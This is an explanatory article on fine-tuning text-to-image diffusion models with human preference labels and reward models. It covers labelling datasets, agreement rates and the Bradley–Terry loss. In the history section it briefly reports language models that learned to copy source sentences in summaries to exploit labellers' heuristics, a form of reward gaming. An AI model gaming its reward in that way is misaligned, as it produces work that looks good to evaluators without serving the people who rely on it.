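# Human preference labels as the reward for fine-tuning image generators

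## Image generators and why they are tuned on human judgements

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images from the web. They can then train it a little further on the judgements of people, called labellers, who look at its pictures and report which ones they prefer. Each recorded judgement, such as "image A is better than image B for this prompt", is a preference label. Collecting labels takes time and money, and tuning needs far more judgements than people can give, so a second network, the reward model, usually stands in for the labellers. It takes a prompt and an image and returns a number, the reward, which should be high when a labeller would approve of the image. The developers adjust the generator so that its pictures get higher rewards.

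### From noise to a picture

The generators in question are mostly diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that such models could produce high-quality pictures, and their recipe begins by ruining some. Take a training image $x_0$ and mix in random noise $\varepsilon$, a little more at each step. After $t$ steps the image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

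where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and on their schedule the original image ends with a weight below 0.01. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and its task is to estimate the noise. Training lowers the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise.

To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards, starting with an array of pure noise. At each step, it uses the network to estimate the noise in the array, removes a small fraction of that estimate, and adds some fresh noise (except at the last step), until a clean image is left. Repeating this a thousand times is slow, and Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a way to sample 10 to 50 times faster without changing how the network is trained.

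The prompt affects every denoising step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and layers inside the denoising network combine those numbers with the half-finished image, so the noise estimate depends on the prompt. The network works on a compressed version of the image, which saves a great deal of computation, and a decoder expands the result into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion, the generator in several of the experiments below, follows this design.

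Each run starts from new noise, so one prompt yields a different picture every time. The generator is therefore in effect a probability distribution over pictures, with some common and others rare. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network on new data or towards a new objective. This shifts the distribution, so the same prompt and starting noise now lead to a different picture. The generator before preference tuning is called the reference model. The extra training can be modest. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) made 10,000 updates to Stable Diffusion on four graphics processors and left its text encoder unchanged.

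### What captions leave out

The noise-prediction objective does not measure what people like. It trains the network to imitate a web photograph captioned "dog on a sofa" whether the photograph is sharp and well composed or blurred and badly lit. The collection contains both kinds, so a network that fits it well will reproduce both. A single captioned image also doesn't show which of two pictures of a dog on a sofa someone would prefer.

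A model can fit the data better and still produce worse pictures, as Ho and colleagues' results show. They trained one version of their model on the proper statistical bound on likelihood (the probability that the model gives to real images) and another on a simplified objective that departs from it. The first fitted the test images slightly better, at 3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75 (lower is better). But its pictures were much worse by FID, which measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. It scored 13.51 against 3.17, where lower is again better. Part of the explanation is that most of the information in an image file describes details too fine to see, and a likelihood objective penalises errors in those too. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) conclude more generally, in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, that likelihood is a poor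 proxy for visual quality.

Captions also limit what a user can ask for. Black and colleagues give the example of file size. People rarely caption an image with its size in kilobytes, so no prompt can request a small file. The same presumably goes for a hand with the right number of fingers, since hardly anyone writes that under a photograph. The web also has few examples of a generator's typical mistakes labelled as mistakes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, add that the prompts people type differ from the captions in the training data. They list the resulting faults: wrong numbers and attributes of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles that most people find unattractive, and harmful content.

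According to *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), the popular approach before preference tuning was to fine-tune on images that experts or automatic scorers had selected. This helps to some extent by giving the generator better images to imitate, but it doesn't evaluate the images the generator itself produces.

Some of the 2023 complaints apply less to newer models. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) lists scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks images for the right objects, counts, colours and positions. Stable Diffusion XL scores 0.39 on counting and 0.15 on position, while GPT-4o scores 0.85 and 0.75. A program can check whether a picture contains four dogs, but it is hard to see what could replace asking people which of two correct pictures of four dogs they prefer.

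### Where the method came from

Researchers training agents in games and simulations had already met the same difficulty. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but easy to see which of two attempts looks more like one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and fitted a reward model to their choices while the agent trained on that reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. They used a reward model because an agent of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people could judge. The labellers in these experiments saw less than 1% of it.

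Christiano and colleagues also found an early case of the method going wrong. In one variant, which used simulated labels, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. As the agent's behaviour changed, it reached situations that the comparisons did not cover. On the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that labelling should continue while the agent trains.

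Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a model's writing. Training on 60,000 comparisons of summaries produced models that copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers rated the results very highly. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labellers were relying on simple heuristics, which the models had learned to exploit.

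Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then described the best-known application in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The problem they identified in language models closely resembles the one above for images, since predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs, trained a reward model on the rankings, and tuned GPT-3 against it. Labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the tuned model follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and did not claim that it follows "human values" in general.

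Image researchers took up the method in early 2023. Lee and colleagues published in February, and Xu and colleagues followed within months with a reward model trained on about 137,000 comparisons of pictures for real users' prompts. The method had to be adapted because the usual tuning algorithms for language models rely on the probability of a whole output, which can't be computed exactly for a diffusion model. Black and colleagues solved this by treating each denoising step as a separate decision, whose probability is easy to compute. Some later methods, including the one in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, train directly on the labels without a reward model. Reward models are still in use, however. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates tuning against HPSv2 and PickScore, two reward models built from human preferences.

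### One prompt through the loop

The procedure has five steps: generate images, collect labels, train a reward model, tune the generator, and evaluate. Lee and colleagues carried out all five on Stable Diffusion v1.5. One of their prompts, "Two green dogs on the table", is a convenient example because there are few photographs of green dogs on the web and anyone can check whether an image matches the prompt.

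They first combined objects with numbers, colours and places to make about 2,700 prompts, then generated up to 60 images from each, for a total of 27,528. The untuned generator often left out part of a request like the one for the dogs, such as the colour, the background or the right count.

Two labellers then viewed the images three at a time and marked each one good or bad depending on whether it matched the prompt. They could skip hard cases. On prompts that combined several requirements, they marked 35.8% of images good and 59.9% bad. Lee and colleagues balanced good and bad labels across the dataset, so these percentages don't exactly measure how often the generator failed, but it was clearly worse at counting than at colour.

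Lee and colleagues then trained a reward model on the labels, with good as 1 and bad as 0. The model takes an image and a prompt and returns a number between 0 and 1. To make the score depend on the exact wording of the prompt, they also produced altered prompts for each image labelled good and trained the model to pick out the original. A good picture of two green dogs should score high with its original prompt and low with "two blue dogs on the table".

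They tuned the generator on its own pictures, weighting each picture by its reward. A picture of the dogs that scores 0.9 counts nine times as much as one that scores 0.1, so training pushes the denoising network towards producing the kind of picture the labellers called good. They also mixed in ordinary web images to keep the generator's output from drifting too far from ordinary pictures.

Lee and colleagues wrote 120 prompts to evaluate the tuned generator, half of them about objects absent from the labelled images. For each prompt, nine raters saw one set of images from the tuned generator and one from the original, without knowing which was which. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine judged the tuned generator's images the better match to the prompt. Lee and colleagues also report that tuning mildly reduced fidelity, which is how realistic and free of defects the images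 are.

The dog prompt is not among those 120 prompts, which mostly ask for one property at a time. The paper shows only sample pictures for it, in which the tuned generator gets the number, the colour and the table right, but the generator had also trained on that prompt. As Black and colleagues point out, Lee and colleagues did only one round of collecting labels and tuning. A second round would collect labels on the tuned generator's pictures, which may differ from anything the labellers saw in the first.

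### Three questions

"The tuning worked" can mean three things, and each needs its own test.

To test whether a reward model matches human preferences, researchers hold back some comparisons during training and count how often the model gives the higher score to the picture that people preferred. Lee and colleagues got about 80% on prompts with new objects. Xu and colleagues got 65% on 6,399 comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. The gap probably has more to do with the prompts than with the networks. Lee and colleagues' prompts asked for things that can be checked, such as two green dogs, while Xu and colleagues used real users' prompts, many of which ask for a mood or a style, which is more a matter of taste.

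Checking whether the samples follow the reward requires no human raters. In Lee and colleagues' study, the average reward on the 120 prompts rose from 0.43 before tuning to 0.79 after. If it had stayed flat, the optimisation would have been at fault, and more labels would not obviously have helped. The rise is weak evidence of anything else, because the tuning was meant to raise this number.

Finding out whether people prefer the tuned generator's pictures requires new judgements of those pictures, and it matters who makes them. Ouyang and colleagues tested their tuned language model with labellers who had produced none of the training data. These labellers preferred the tuned model about as often as the original labellers did.

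Good answers to the first two questions do not guarantee a good answer to the third. A reward model's scores may match labellers' judgements of the untuned generator's pictures but be wrong about the new ones, much as the reward for Pong was. The scores may also fail to reflect some changes at all. When Lee and colleagues left the web images out of the tuning, the pictures drifted further from real photographs, with FID worsening from 16.76 to 21.02, but the average reward was still 0.79.

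In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tested the reward without any tuning. They generated 16 images per prompt with the original Stable Diffusion, kept the four with the highest reward, and compared them with four chosen at random. In 46% of the comparisons, at least seven of nine raters found that the selected images matched the prompt better, with no loss of fidelity. The reward was therefore good enough to choose among the original generator's images, and the loss of fidelity after tuning must have come from the process of training on the reward.

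## What a labeller reports

A reward model learns from preference labels. To produce one, a labeller sees a prompt $c$ and images $x_1, \dots, x_k$, reads a question $q$ and gives an answer $y$. The label is the tuple $(c, x_1, \dots, x_k, q, y)$. It records one person's answer to one question about particular images on one occasion, so it doesn't measure how good an image is in general.

Datasets tend to keep the prompt, the images and the labeller's answer. The question labellers were asked is usually in a separate guidance document, and the labeller's identity may be missing. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) did not track who made each of the almost 800,000 choices in HPD v2, the dataset described in *Human Preference Score v2*.

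### Forms of label

Lee and colleagues' labellers marked each picture of the green dogs good or bad. These labels judge each picture on its own, so someone who sees three failures can call all three bad. But they don't show which of two good pictures is better, and labellers may differ on how good a picture must be to count as good.

A choice between two images captures small differences and doesn't require labellers to share a standard. But a labeller who dislikes both images still has to choose, and the label doesn't record whether they liked either one. Without a tie option, a guess is also recorded as a preference. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application where people type a prompt, see two images, and pick one or declare a tie. In a pilot, this format did better on both user engagement and agreement between raters than showing two or four images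 without a tie option. After each choice, the application replaces the rejected image with a new one, so the same image can win many comparisons in a row.

Rankings produce more comparisons for each prompt a labeller reads, since $k$ images form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. In the ImageReward dataset, Xu and colleagues had labellers sort four to nine images into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. Two images in the same slot count as a tie. With nine images, four of the slots must hold two images each, so the labeller has to declare ties in four of the 36 pairs even with a strict order in mind. The two-image limit also prevents labellers from recording a tie between three equally good images.

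The pairwise choices taken from one ranking depend on each other, because someone who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. Six independent choices between pairs of four images can come out in 64 ways, but there are only 24 strict rankings of four images. A ranking therefore can't reveal a labeller who would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wu and colleagues' 798,090 choices come from about 111,500 rankings.

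Ratings on separate qualities can capture information that comparisons leave out. Before ranking the images, Xu and colleagues' labellers scored each one from 1 to 7 on overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity, and ticked boxes for particular defects. They found malformed bodies in about 21% of images, averaged over prompt categories. Comparisons alone could not have produced that figure, because one image can still win when both contain malformed bodies. However, labellers may use the scale differently, so one labeller's 5 may be another's 4. The ratings also can't serve as an independent check on the rankings, because the software rejected any ranking that contradicted the labeller's own scores.

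Some labels are inferred from what users do, without asking them anything. For *Human Preference Score*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the chat history of a Discord channel where a bot generates images on request. The bot usually returned four images, and the user could send one back for refinement. They treated the image sent back as the preferred one and collected 25,205 choices by 2,659 users, a dataset now known as HPD v1. These users had a real interest in the result. However, a user might send back the image with the most promising composition, expecting the bot to fix the face, even if they liked another image better as it was. The choice also doesn't show how the user would rank the rejected images.

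### The instruction is part of the label

Kirstain and colleagues ask users which image they prefer and let them choose their own criteria. Xu and colleagues give labellers several pages of guidance with three criteria: match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness (no toxic or distressing content). Fidelity and harmlessness usually outweigh match to the prompt. Match to the prompt takes priority when one image matches clearly better, is only slightly worse on the other two criteria, and has no fault in a sensitive area such as a person's body.

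For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues asked labellers to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Labellers were told to put an image first if it surpassed another in looks and fidelity, even if the other matched the prompt better. If two images were about equally attractive, they were to rank the one that matched the prompt better first. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor dataset, HPDv3, whose labellers chose between images based on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed standard for weighing these criteria.

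The prompt can also change before it reaches the labeller. Xu and colleagues attached machine translations into Chinese, and their guidance lets labellers score an image without understanding every word of the prompt. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' requests, because many consisted largely of style words, some of them contradictory. About 15% of the DiffusionDB prompts named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. One user asked for the goddess Isis as a "renaissance oil painting" and added the names of two artists and the words "realism" and "hyperrealist". The rewritten prompt asks only for a regal depiction of the goddess, so an image in Renaissance style no longer matches the request better than one in another style. The rewriting makes the labeller's task clearer but drops some of what the user wanted.

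A labeller's rating also depends on what the picture is for. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses ratings from people who had to imagine each picture as a phone background, a T-shirt or a slide. It gives the example of someone who may want a photorealistic owl for a presentation and a less realistic one for a T-shirt. The guidance for ImageReward and HPD v2 doesn't specify a purpose, so labellers presumably supplied their own.

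Two automatic scorers offer a rough test of whether these differences show up in the labels. CLIP measures how well an image matches a text, while an aesthetic predictor from LAION, an organisation that publishes image datasets, rates looks without using the prompt. On HPD v2, the aesthetic predictor picks the labellers' preferred image 76.8% of the time and CLIP 65.1%. On Pick-a-Pic, CLIP does better, scoring 60.8 against the aesthetic predictor's 56.8, which is chance level on the measure Kirstain and colleagues use. The aesthetic score therefore predicts the labels well on HPD v2, where the instruction puts looks first, but hardly at all on Pick-a-Pic, where users judge pictures for their own prompts.

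The instruction doesn't explain all of this. HPD v2 compares generators of very unequal quality, so the uglier image is often easy to spot, whereas the Pick-a-Pic images come from a few fairly similar models. ImageReward's labellers also put fidelity ahead of the match to the prompt, yet the aesthetic predictor correctly predicts only 57.4% of their choices, about the same as CLIP. A cleaner test would change the wording of the instruction and keep the images the same.

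### How often people agree

The table lists the main datasets. The last row covers votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare images without knowing which models made them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on these votes.

| Dataset and date | Size | Labellers | Question | Agreement |
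|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1, 2023 | 25,205 choices, mostly one of four | 2,659 Discord users | None; users send an image back for refinement | Outsiders predict 42.0% of choices (chance 26.1%) |
| ImageReward, 2023 | 8,878 prompts, 136,892 pairs | Staff of a professional labelling company | Match, fidelity and harmlessness, with rules for conflicts | 65.3% between labellers, 71.2% between researchers |
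| Pick-a-Pic, 2023 | 583,747 training examples | 4,375 users who wrote their own prompts | Which do you prefer, or is it a tie? | Outsiders score 68.0 (chance 56.8) |
| HPD v2, March to June 2023 | 798,090 choices | 50 contract labellers and 7 checkers | Looks first, then match to the prompt | 78.1% |
| HPDv3, 2025 | 1.17 million comparisons | 9 to 19 per pair; Midjourney users for some of the data | Aesthetics, match and coherence | 76.5% "convergence", a different measure |
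| Arena votes, April 2025 to June 2026 | About 5 million votes | Visitors to the site | A blind choice between two models' images | – |

The dataset sizes measure different things. Most HPD v2 choices come from one person's ranking of four images, while many people judged each pair in most of HPDv3. Pick-a-Pic's size also includes many repeated prompts. Wu and colleagues found that the 4.7% of its distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times account for 34.9% of its examples.

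The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two labellers give the same answer. Without ties, guessing gives 50%. Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. Labellers agreed with one another 65.3% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 71.2% of the time. The researchers' figure has a spread of 11 points either way, so this doesn't establish that researchers agree more often than labellers.

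To see what 65.3% means, suppose a share $p$ of people would choose the more popular image of a pair. Two people picked at random then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If people split in the same proportion on every pair, 65.3% agreement would imply $p \approx 0.78$, a split of 78 to 22. But the same rate would result if everyone agreed on about three pairs in ten and chose at random on the rest. There is a majority view to learn on every pair in the first case, but only on about three in ten in the second. Wu and colleagues concede that it is usually hard to tell whether their labellers disagreed because of noise or because they had different aesthetic criteria.

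The formula can also be used to check reported figures. Since $p$ is at least one half, it is never smaller than $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so a person should match the majority at least as often as they match another person. The HPD v2 figures fit this, with two people agreeing 78.1% of the time and one person agreeing with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. In ImageReward, however, labellers reportedly matched the majority on only 53.9% of pairs, well below the 65.3% agreement between two individuals. Ties and the small sample may contribute to this, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the others.

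The HPD v2 labellers were probably not much more consistent than ImageReward's. Their agreement depends heavily on which generators they are comparing. It reaches 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, a much weaker system, and drops to 61.6% for two older systems of similar quality. The ImageReward images all come from Stable Diffusion, and when the HPD v2 labellers compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0, they agreed 65.2% of the time, almost exactly the ImageReward rate. A high agreement rate can therefore result from easy pairs as much as from careful labellers. Developers who compare only the best current generators, whose pictures differ less, can expect lower agreement.

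Ma and colleagues report 76.5% for HPDv3 on a measure they call convergence, which is not directly comparable with agreement rates. For HPD v2, they report 59.9% convergence, while Wu and colleagues report 78.1% agreement. HPDv3's higher convergence suggests that its labels are more consistent, though Ma and colleagues also kept only pairs with high agreement for training.

### Outsiders and users

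Pick-a-Pic tested how well outsiders, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, could predict what a user chose. They received one point for giving the same answer as the user, half a point if exactly one of the two had declared a tie, and nothing otherwise. Because of the half points, chance on this measure is 56.8 instead of 50. The outsiders scored 68.0, about a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score.

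Kirstain and colleagues explain this by saying that a user starts with an idea, perhaps an incomplete one, and writes a prompt that may leave out details, while an outsider sees only the prompt. This is plausible, and a result from HPD v1 is consistent with it. People who tried to guess which image a Discord user had sent back were right 42.0% of the time, about a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score.

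Still, ignorance of the user's idea cannot be the whole explanation. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on these labels, was given only the prompt and the pictures, yet it scored 70.5, at least as well as the outsiders' 68.0. The difference is too small to be reliable with 500 test examples. The model had learned from thousands of users what users tend to like, while each outsider presumably relied on their own taste. Some of the disagreement must also come from users who would choose differently on another day. Showing users their own pairs again a week later would help measure this, since they know what they had in mind.

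### The prettier image that ignores half the prompt

Suppose a user asks for a cat with two horns on its head, a prompt from Wu and colleagues' guidance. The user picks image A, a beautiful cat without horns, over image B, which has the horns and no obvious faults but is plain.

The label depends on each dataset's instructions. In Pick-a-Pic, A wins because the user chose it. A labeller following the HPD v2 rules would also put A first if it is clearly more attractive and better made. Under the ImageReward rules, B should win because it matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse in other respects. Lee and colleagues' labellers, who judged only the match to the prompt, would have called B good and A bad. Reward models trained on these different labels would therefore differ in whether the horns affect their scores.

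The user's label is correct even though the generator failed to do what the user asked, because the question was which image the user prefers, and the user prefers A. But the label can't be used to judge prompt adherence (whether the image shows what the prompt asked for). A generator that learns to draw beautiful cats without horns has become better at making images this user prefers, but worse at following prompts.

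There is a case for siding with the user, because people often don't know exactly what they want until they see it, and a prompt is only a rough description of it. But the user may still want the horns and have picked A as the better starting point for another attempt. Someone who needs an illustration of a horned cat for a children's book can't use A at all. The label doesn't distinguish between these people, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

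Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often selects more attractive images than CLIP does, though these sometimes follow the prompt less faithfully. Ban and colleagues found that a reward trained on Arena votes captures overall appeal but is largely insensitive to whether every requested object is present. This may be partly because a missing object seldom decides a vote when the prompt lists a dozen things. Ban and colleagues added a separate reward for prompt adherence, based on a checklist for each prompt.

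### Asking finer questions

If one answer mixes looks with prompt adherence, labellers can be asked about the two separately. Xu and colleagues collected separate ratings but used them mainly to study what was wrong with the images, and trained their reward model on the rankings. It is not entirely clear whether finer labels also make a better reward model.

Collins and colleagues compared reward models using about 5,000 images, each of which nine people had rated from 1 to 4 for satisfaction. They trained one model directly on the average rating. The others first predicted up to twelve attributes and then combined them into a score. Eight attributes described the image, such as whether it was distorted, photorealistic or funny, and four described how it matched the prompt's nouns, adjectives, verbs and relations. The model trained on the average rating was better at predicting people's ratings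 of new images. It also cost less, assuming each attribute costs as much to collect as an overall rating.

People were then asked to choose between images picked by a coarse reward model and images picked by a fine-grained one. The coarse model's picks got 25.6% of the votes and the fine-grained model's 24.9%, with the rest unsure. Raters were often less sure when asked about single attributes, and in 98.6% of cases they could not say which image was funnier. Rating attributes also takes longer. By Collins and colleagues' timings, a comparison on all eight image attributes takes about 186 seconds, against 53 for one overall comparison.

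The result has a serious limitation, however, because the attribute labels used for training came from AI models, while the satisfaction ratings came from people. If the AI models judged "captivating" differently from people, the finer labels would have failed for that reason alone. The experiment also tested only one design, which ended in a simple weighted sum. Such a sum can't account for the fact that good lighting is worth nothing if the face is distorted.

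In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues invented a rule for good images, so they knew which attributes mattered. The rule checked whether an image was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. A reward model trained on those three attributes did better than one trained only on the final verdict. Adding irrelevant attributes helped little, and performance dropped sharply when the model had only irrelevant ones. This test was easier than a real one, because the rule used the same AI-generated attribute labels as the training. Still, it suggests an explanation for the first experiment. More detailed questions help when they cover the attributes raters care about, and nobody had established which attributes those were.

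More recently, researchers have tried to find the right questions automatically. Ban and colleagues describe a 2026 system, Autorubric-T2I, that starts with many candidate criteria and uses human preference data to select and weight the ones that best separate preferred images from rejected ones. Ban and colleagues' own checklists take about 18 questions from each prompt, and a model answers them. This largely settles what to ask about prompt adherence, because a user who asks for a horned cat has already listed the horns and the cat. No such list exists for what makes one picture of a horned cat more beautiful than another, so a single overall comparison may still be the best question to ask about beauty.

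## How labels become a reward

Most preference datasets record choices between pictures, but tuning a generator requires a numerical score for each picture. To convert choices into scores, developers assume a rule that links the two. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual rule in 1952, and Ban and colleagues fitted it to their five million Arena votes.

### The Bradley–Terry model

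Suppose each picture $x$ has a positive strength $s(x,c)$ for the prompt $c$. A labeller who compares pictures A and B chooses A with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

A picture three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons in four. Since a network's output can be any number, positive or negative, it is convenient to let it output the logarithm of the strength, $r = \ln s$. Substituting $s = e^r$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

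$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are the same.

The rule assumes that preference odds multiply, which can be tested. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the odds are 7 to 3 each time, so A should beat C by 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time. If most people preferred C to A instead, no set of scores could fit all three results.

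To train the network, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice that a labeller actually made. With $x_w$ as the winner and $x_l$ as the loser, the loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)\right].$$

When the model gives both pictures in a pair the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred picture scores 2 higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The slope of the loss is also about seven times as steep in the second case as in the first. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the model disagrees with the label, whether the model is wrong or the labeller clicked the wrong picture.

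Now suppose 100 labellers compare two pictures of green dogs and 70 choose A. If $d$ is the reward gap, the total loss is $-70\log\sigma(d) - 30\log\sigma(-d)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(d) = 0.7$, so

$$d = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

Even 100 votes leave a good deal of uncertainty, and the true gap could easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.3.

Datasets rarely have 100 votes on one pair, and many have only one vote per pair. If the network were trained on only one such pair, the loss would keep falling however large the gap between the two scores became. But the network uses the same weights for every pair and has to give similar pictures similar scores, so votes on other pairs limit the gap. Even so, Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward quickly overfitted its training data, and they froze some of its layers to improve its accuracy.

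How developers select pairs also affects what the gaps mean. Of the comparisons they commissioned for HPDv3, Ma and colleagues kept for training only those with a confidence score of at least 0.95, which in their examples means that all but one labeller agreed. They would have discarded the comparison between the two green dogs. The size of the gap on a contested pair is therefore mostly extrapolated from pairs that nearly everyone agreed about.

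### Ties and good-or-bad labels

The basic loss needs a winner, so it can't use a tie. Kirstain and colleagues solved this for PickScore by giving each comparison a target $(p_A, p_B)$. The target is $(1, 0)$ if the user chose A, $(0, 1)$ if the user chose B, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. They then minimise

$$\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} p_i\left(\log p_i - \log \hat p_i\right)$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability the model gives to picture $i$. When there is a winner, this is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie, it is lowest when both pictures have the same score.

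In PickScore, a tie therefore counts as half a vote for each picture. If 60 people choose A, 20 choose B and 20 declare a tie, the fitted gap is 0.85, the same as for 70 votes against 30. Xu and colleagues leave ties out of the training pairs, so the count is 60 against 20 and the gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. PickScore's treatment seems better because a tie is evidence that the pictures are close. But it gives the same result for 100 people who don't care which picture they get and 100 who care a great deal and split evenly.

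Lee and colleagues fitted a score $r(x,c)$ to good-or-bad labels by minimising the squared error $(y - r(x,c))^2$, where $y$ is 1 for good and 0 for bad. If 70 of 100 labellers call a picture good, the best-fitting score is 0.7. The score estimates the share of people who would approve of the picture, without comparing it with another.

This makes scores from different prompts comparable. If a picture of two green dogs scores 0.7 and a picture of four tigers scores 0.4, fewer people would accept the tigers. But two pictures that everyone accepts both score 1, even if everyone prefers the same one. That matters little when the labels only record whether there are two dogs and whether they are green. Lee and colleagues expected rankings to be more useful for artistic or open-ended prompts.

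### What comparisons leave open

Suppose someone adds a number $g(c)$, which depends only on the prompt, to the score of every picture for that prompt. The gap between two of those pictures becomes

$$\big(r_A + g(c)\big) - \big(r_B + g(c)\big) = r_A - r_B.$$

Comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of pictures for the same prompt. Adding the same amount to all of those scores changes neither the predicted votes nor the loss. The network still gives each prompt some overall score level, but nothing in the labels shows whether that level is right.

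*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that developers train many reward models on pairs but use them to score single pictures. This is harmless when choosing the best of several pictures for one prompt, or when comparing two generators on the same prompts, because the unknown $g(c)$ cancels. It doesn't cancel when comparing scores from different prompts. For example, HPSv3 gives the generator Kolors an average of 11.79 on character prompts and 9.87 on design prompts, but this doesn't show that Kolors is better at characters.

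The gap also hides how people disagree. Imagine one population in which everyone mildly prefers A and would choose it seven times out of ten. In a second population, three quarters of people choose A nine times out of ten, and the other quarter choose B nine times out of ten. The second population's share for A is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

so both populations produce 70 votes for A and a gap of 0.85. Fitting the two groups separately would give gaps of +2.20 and −2.20, so 0.85 describes nobody in the second population. Yet a generator that learns to make pictures like A would slightly please everyone in the first and give a quarter of the second what they dislike.

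Collecting more votes of the same kind would only estimate the 0.85 more precisely. Asking each person twice would distinguish the two populations, because people would repeat their answer 58% of the time in the first and 82% in the second. Another option is to fit a separate reward to each person or group, but this requires knowing who made each label.

### The networks that produce the score

In 2023, developers built reward models from networks that could already relate pictures to text. PickScore is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, and the fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. One encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, another does the same for the picture, and the reward is the inner product of the two lists times a learned constant. Because the picture is encoded separately from the prompt, its list has to cover anything that might appear in a prompt.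 ImageReward uses BLIP instead and combines the features of the prompt and picture before it computes the score. When Xu and colleagues trained both networks on the same data, BLIP predicted 65.1% of held-out choices and CLIP predicted 63.0%.

HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that can answer questions about pictures. A small added network turns the model's internal features into a score. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 on 1.5 million pairs, including some from Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward. When they compared backbones under the same conditions, accuracy on HPDv3's test pairs was 63.5% with CLIP, 66.3% with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, and 76.9% with the 7-billion-parameter version.

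They also changed the loss, because labels contain mistakes and the ordinary loss doesn't allow for uncertainty in the scores. For each picture, HPSv3 outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $u$. The reward is now a bell-shaped distribution with that mean and spread. To predict a choice, the method averages the logistic function over all the rewards the two pictures might have:

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(r_A - r_B)\right], \qquad r_A \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_A, u_A^2),\quad r_B \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_B, u_B^2)$$

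The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the picture that the labellers chose. A standard approximation shows the effect of the spread:

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{1 + \pi(u_A^2 + u_B^2)/8}}\right)$$

A wider spread pulls the predicted chance of A towards 0.5. Suppose A's mean is 2 higher than B's. With no spread, the predicted chance of A is 0.88. With a spread of 1.5 for each picture, it is about 0.77. The wider spread raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.26 if the labeller preferred A, and lowers it from 2.13 to about 1.46 if the labeller preferred B. Training should therefore widen the spread for kinds of pictures where labellers often prefer the one with the lower mean.

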